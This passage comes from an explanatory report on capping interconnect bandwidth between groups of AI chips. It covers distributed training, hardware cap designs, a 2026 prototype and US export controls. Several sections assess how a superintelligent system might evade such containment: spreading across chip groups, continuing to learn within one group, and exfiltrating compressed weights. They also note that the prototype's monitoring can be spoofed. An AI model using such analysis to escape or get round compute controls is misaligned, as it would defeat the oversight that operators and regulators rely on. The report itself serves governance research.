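Adding replicas alone would not work. In the original DiLoCo experiments, using more than eight workers brought little improvement. The Google team found that 16 groups did slightly worse than eight on image tests with a small model, though it expected larger models and more training text to reduce the problem. A run a thousand times larger would therefore need much bigger sites, not just 20,000 participants with one server each.

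#### Home connections

Memory limits home users before bandwidth does. At 16 bytes per weight, an RTX 5090 gaming card can train a model with at most two billion weights. Holding the training state of a 100-billion-weight model would take fifty cards, so home users would have to join their cards into pipelines, with each card holding part of the model.

A card in the middle of the pipeline has to upload an activation vector and a gradient vector for every token. If each vector has 12,288 two-byte numbers and the card uses a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second, the pipeline is limited to about 50 tokens per second. At that speed, training on a trillion tokens would take more than 600 years.

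With the 99% compression that Pluralis reported, the limit rises to about 5,000 tokens per second. Around 77 such pipelines, or some 3,900 cards, could process a trillion tokens in a month if the cards kept up and hardly any dropped out. The pipelines would also have to exchange updates over the same connections, so the true number would be higher. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak, so gathering enough cards is conceivable. But the model would be roughly the scale of Covenant-72B. Matching the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in a month would take more than three million cards.

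## Limiting interconnect on purpose

Links between cities are slow because fast ones cost money, not because anyone wanted to contain an AI system. A government could create a barrier deliberately by requiring chips to come in small groups, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. Most proposals of this kind aim to stop people training large models while still letting them run existing ones, so an interconnect cap designed this way may do little to stop a finished system from spreading.

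### Ways to build a cap

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a design called the Fixed Set in January 2024. They were looking for technical changes that would let companies export chips that American rules would otherwise restrict, according to the paper's subtitle as listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*.

In a Fixed Set, the maker assembles a group of chips that exchange data at high speed only with each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a secure component that would check the group's connections and built-in software, and disable the chips if somebody had changed either. Repairs are a problem because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the group has to reject any chip it doesn't recognise.

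Another proposed version is adjustable. Each chip would have a cryptographic identity and communicate only with approved chips, up to a number that a regulator can raise or lower. One way to enforce this is to encrypt everything that leaves a chip and control who gets the keys. The H100 already has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the computer's main processor, but encrypting NVLink traffic would probably require new ones. Both versions have to resist physical tampering by the chips' owners, and a few compromised chips might be enough to pass gradients between groups.

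*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting a secure processor between each chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that permanently disables the chip if anyone breaks in. The chips would communicate slowly by default, but an owner could join some of them into a fast group as long as the group's total arithmetic speed stayed below a limit. A cap on outside traffic could apply to the average over several days, so the owner could load data quickly before a job and collect the results afterwards.

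Scher and Thiergart propose a version that needs no new chips. It uses networking equipment with a physical switch between a normal speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, and a slow one, such as one megabit per second. Inspectors and security cameras check the switch's position. Loading Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights at the slow speed would take about 75 days, so owners would occasionally need the fast setting, perhaps once every 48 hours. But a country that left the agreement could remove the limits just as easily.

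#### Chips with no networking circuits

The 2023 suggestion that robots should use chips without the circuits for joining a cluster amounts to a cap with one chip per group.

Leaving out those circuits would not be enough, because the chip still has to exchange data with the rest of the machine, and the machine may have its own network connection. NVIDIA's recent gaming cards have no NVLink, yet volunteers can run a language model together on gaming cards over the Internet. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming cards and connected them for training, which broke NVIDIA's terms of service.

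A useful limit would therefore have to cover the whole robot. It could apply only to outgoing data, because every transfer between two robots needs a sender. Robots could then still receive software updates at full speed. But a robot that streams video to a remote operator might need to send four megabits per second. The same connection could carry about 15 activation vectors per second at 32 kilobytes each, which is slow but not useless.

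### Why a cap separates training from inference

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) use DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, to show how much the two jobs differ. Scher supervised their work in a project with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk.

A full set of gradients for R1 takes 1.34 terabytes at two bytes per gradient. In ordinary data parallelism, each replica sends and receives about that much at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second. If each GPU handles up to 10,000 tokens per second during inference, a replica on 72 GPUs handles up to 720,000, which is 1.4 megabytes per second at two bytes per token. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, the two rates are 10¹¹ and 10⁶ bytes per second, so training needs roughly 100,000 times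 as much communication between replicas.

The difference grows with the size of the model. On the same chips, a model twice as large takes about twice as long per training step and has twice as many gradients, so its gradient traffic per second stays the same. But it handles about half as many tokens per second in inference, so the ratio of gradient traffic to token traffic doubles.

Low-communication training makes the difference between training and inference traffic much smaller. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a group of 128 H100s sends 131 gigabytes per second when training Llama 3.1 conventionally, but needs at most 85 kilobytes per second for inference. They assume that better training methods could send 100 times less data, 100 times less often, which would reduce the training traffic to about 13 megabytes per second. Their example cap of one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second would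 still slow such a run about a hundredfold.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a looser cap of one megabyte per second. Under Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, this would slow the same run by a factor of only about 13. A three-month run would take more than three years, which would deter most companies but perhaps not a patient government. But the cap is still slightly below the 1.4 megabytes per second estimated for a busy group running R1. Compressing the text would bring that traffic under the cap, since Scher and Thiergart expect a token could take less than one bit.

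Splitting one replica across groups would not help someone train under the cap. At 32 kilobytes per activation vector, a pipeline could process only about 30 tokens per second, so training on a trillion tokens would take about 1,000 years.

### The prototype

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin reported testing an interconnect cap on two rented servers, each with two A100 GPUs. Software on each server recorded the traffic between the servers.

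| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second, with almost nothing in between |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

One study found that a hard interconnect limit of one megabyte per second would stop its training runs from finishing in a reasonable time without interfering with text, image or video generation. Loading a model exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for that.

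The measured difference between training and text generation is probably larger than it would be in a commercial data centre. In the training runs, the servers shared one copy of the model, so they had to exchange weights as well as gradients at every step. The text model ran on a single server and received only one request every two seconds.

DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still easy to see. The prototype also raises an alarm if more than two gigabytes cross the link in an hour, so even with the traffic spread out evenly, the run would have had to last at least 50 hours to avoid setting it off. The run without DiLoCo, at two gigabytes per second, must have taken about an hour and a half.

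The test used only basic DiLoCo, without the strong compression that Covenant-72B used. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider further progress in distributed training the main threat to their method. They acknowledge that four GPUs and small models are a poor imitation of a commercial cluster. They call the current version "trivially spoofable", because the chips' owner runs the monitoring software and could falsify its reports. They mention that another developer, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits traffic with separate network processors, which would probably be harder to falsify.

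#### Learning inside a group

Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference. A cap would still make this training difficult to spread across groups if each group needed a full set of new weights. Sending R1's 1.34 terabytes of weights at one megabyte per second would take more than 15 days. But some methods would require sending much less data because they change only a small fraction of the weights.

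A cap also doesn't restrict training inside one group. At 16 bytes per weight, 128 H100s have enough memory to train a model with about 600 billion weights, with a little room left for activations. Running at 40% of peak speed for a year, they could do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is three times the training compute of Covenant-72B, but only about 1/300 of the estimate for Grok 4. It would not be enough to train a leading model from scratch but might improve one considerably, so a superintelligent system confined to a single group could continue to learn.

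### What a cap does to a finished system

A finished system that fits inside one group of chips can run there at full speed. Copies in different groups could also work together by exchanging text, because a link of one megabyte per second carries about 500,000 tokens each second.

A system too large for one group would have to send activations between groups. With a limit of one megabyte per second and 32 kilobytes of activations per token, it could process about 30 tokens per second in total, regardless of how many groups it used or how many texts it worked on. At Scher and Thiergart's figure of 125 kilobytes per second, the total would be about four tokens per second.

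Thirty tokens per second would be far too slow for a company with millions of users, but it adds up to 2.6 million tokens a day. If the model needed only two groups in the same building, it could generate a single text at nearly that full rate. With 20 groups, each vector would take 33 milliseconds to cross each of the 19 links between them, so the model could generate a single text at 1.6 tokens per second at most.

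Reading would be a bigger problem than writing. A 32,000-token document would take about 17 minutes to read at one megabyte per second and more than two hours at 125 kilobytes per second. A system that had to read long documents or reread its own notes would spend most of its time waiting for data.

#### More memory in each group

The barrier weakens as chips gain memory, because a larger model can then fit inside one group. The table shows the largest model that would fit at one byte per weight.

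| Chips in a group | H100s, 80 gigabytes each | Rubin GPUs, 288 gigabytes each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 trillion weights | 1.15 trillion |
| 8 | 0.64 trillion | 2.3 trillion |
| 72 | 5.8 trillion | 20.7 trillion |
| 128 | 10.2 trillion | 36.9 trillion |

Scher and Thiergart suggest that limiting chips to very small groups, perhaps of four, could prevent people from running large models efficiently. They point out that the version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights doesn't fit on eight H100s at two bytes per weight. But it would fit easily on four Rubin GPUs.

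Suppose a superintelligent system needs 100 terabytes of memory, the amount in ten groups of 128 H100s. If that requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year, the system would fit in one group after about two years. It would fit in a group of 128 Rubin GPUs after only about 11 months.

A regulator could avoid part of this problem by limiting the memory in each group rather than the number of chips. But groups small enough to keep out a very large system would make ordinary inference expensive. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of around 128 chips may be much more efficient than the smallest groups that can hold a model, and NVIDIA already sells racks of 72 chips.

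#### Keeping the weights in

A bandwidth cap could do more to confine a system by slowing the removal of its weights. A one-terabyte model takes 20 seconds to send over a fast leased line but more than 11 days at one megabyte per second. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed upload limits for this purpose in 2024, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Anthropic's security measures include such limits.

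The limit would have to apply to the data centre as a whole, because otherwise each group could send out a different part of the model. It would also have to stay in force while the owner loaded new models at high speed. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress the weights to about one bit each. A model with a trillion weights would then take only 35 hours to send. Upload limits therefore give somebody time to notice the theft, but they don't protect weights that have already been sent.

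### The A800 and the H800

The United States has already tried a mild limit on interconnect. Its October 2022 export rules restricted the sale to China of chips that exceeded both 600 gigabytes per second for links to other chips and an arithmetic score of 4,800. The score is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by how many bits each number has. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992.

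NVIDIA responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower links and nearly the same arithmetic speed for AI. The A800's links carried 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600, and the H800's carried 400 instead of the H100's 900, counting both directions.

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, from which it later made R1, on 2,048 H800s. The main training run covered 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months. DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism, restricted each token to sub-networks on at most four servers, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. Working around the slower links clearly took some effort and computing power, but the engineers still produced one of the best open models of the time.

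DeepSeek's use of the H800 is weak evidence about the caps proposed for AI agreements, which are far stricter. The H800's links carry 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, or 200,000 times the prototype's limit. The export rules also did not limit the network between servers, which gave each of DeepSeek's GPUs 50 gigabytes per second. The episode shows that good engineers can work around links half as fast as usual, and that a chip maker will design products to fall just below a published threshold.

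The American government drew a similar conclusion. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, it dropped the interconnect threshold in 2023 because the threshold was too easy to get around, and lowered the arithmetic score to 1,600. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also simplified the definition of a restricted chip and required licences for the A800 and H800.

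NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, was much slower at arithmetic than an H100 but had more memory and full-speed NVLink. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes it as optimised for inference and reports that three Chinese firms had ordered more than 1.3 million. At 96 gigabytes each, those chips could hold about 12,000 copies of a ten-terabyte model in memory. The revised rules made it harder for China to buy chips for training but still let it buy chips that were very good at running a finished system.

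The United States later loosened its policy. Since January 2026, officials have considered direct exports case by case if a chip's arithmetic score is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*. Neither threshold limits interconnect.

Limits on individual chips also don't restrict how many a country buys. In August 2025, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed keeping China's total computing power below 10% of America's, to avoid what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". A cap on the links between groups of chips addresses the same problem by making it harder to use many chips as one.

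### Chips that carry no cap

The main weakness of a cap built into chips is that the chips already in use don't have one. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the number of uncapped chips grows with every year of delay, and that changes to chip designs could take several years to reach production. Petrie and colleagues point out that there would be little point in setting the limit on new groups of chips below the size of cluster that anyone could build from uncapped ones.

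New chips could quickly outnumber the old ones. Suppose the installed base is about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, every chip made after that has a cap, and production keeps growing 2.5 times per year. Suppose also that a tenth of the uncapped chips break or go out of use each year. The last two columns of the table use the earlier example of a system that needs 10,000 H100s at first and then, each year, a third as many as the year before.

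| End of year | Uncapped chips, millions of H100-equivalents | Share of all chips | H100s needed per copy | Copies the uncapped chips could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50 | 100% | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| 2027 | 45 | 35% | 3,333 | 13,500 |
| 2028 | 40.5 | 12% | 1,111 | 36,000 |
| 2029 | 36.5 | 4% | 370 | 98,000 |

By the end of 2029, uncapped chips would be a small part of the total but could run about 20 times as many copies as at the start. To keep that number from rising, two thirds of the remaining uncapped chips would have to go out of use every year. Production may well grow more slowly than assumed here, and then the old chips would remain a larger share for longer. The retirement rate is also a guess, and owners who replace their chips may sell the old ones to smaller companies, which would make them harder to track.

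The weakness matters less for a policy aimed only at training. Frontier training runs need more chips each year, so a fixed stock of old ones becomes less useful for them. However, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that developers could feasibly train large models across sites too small for proposed rules to cover, so regulators would need other safeguards, such as tracking chips.

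Adding caps to existing data centres would work faster than waiting for chips to wear out. The networking equipment Scher and Thiergart describe could impose the caps wherever inspectors had access. But even if the five largest owners accepted caps, the chips outside the scheme could run hundreds of copies of a system that needed 10,000 H100s.
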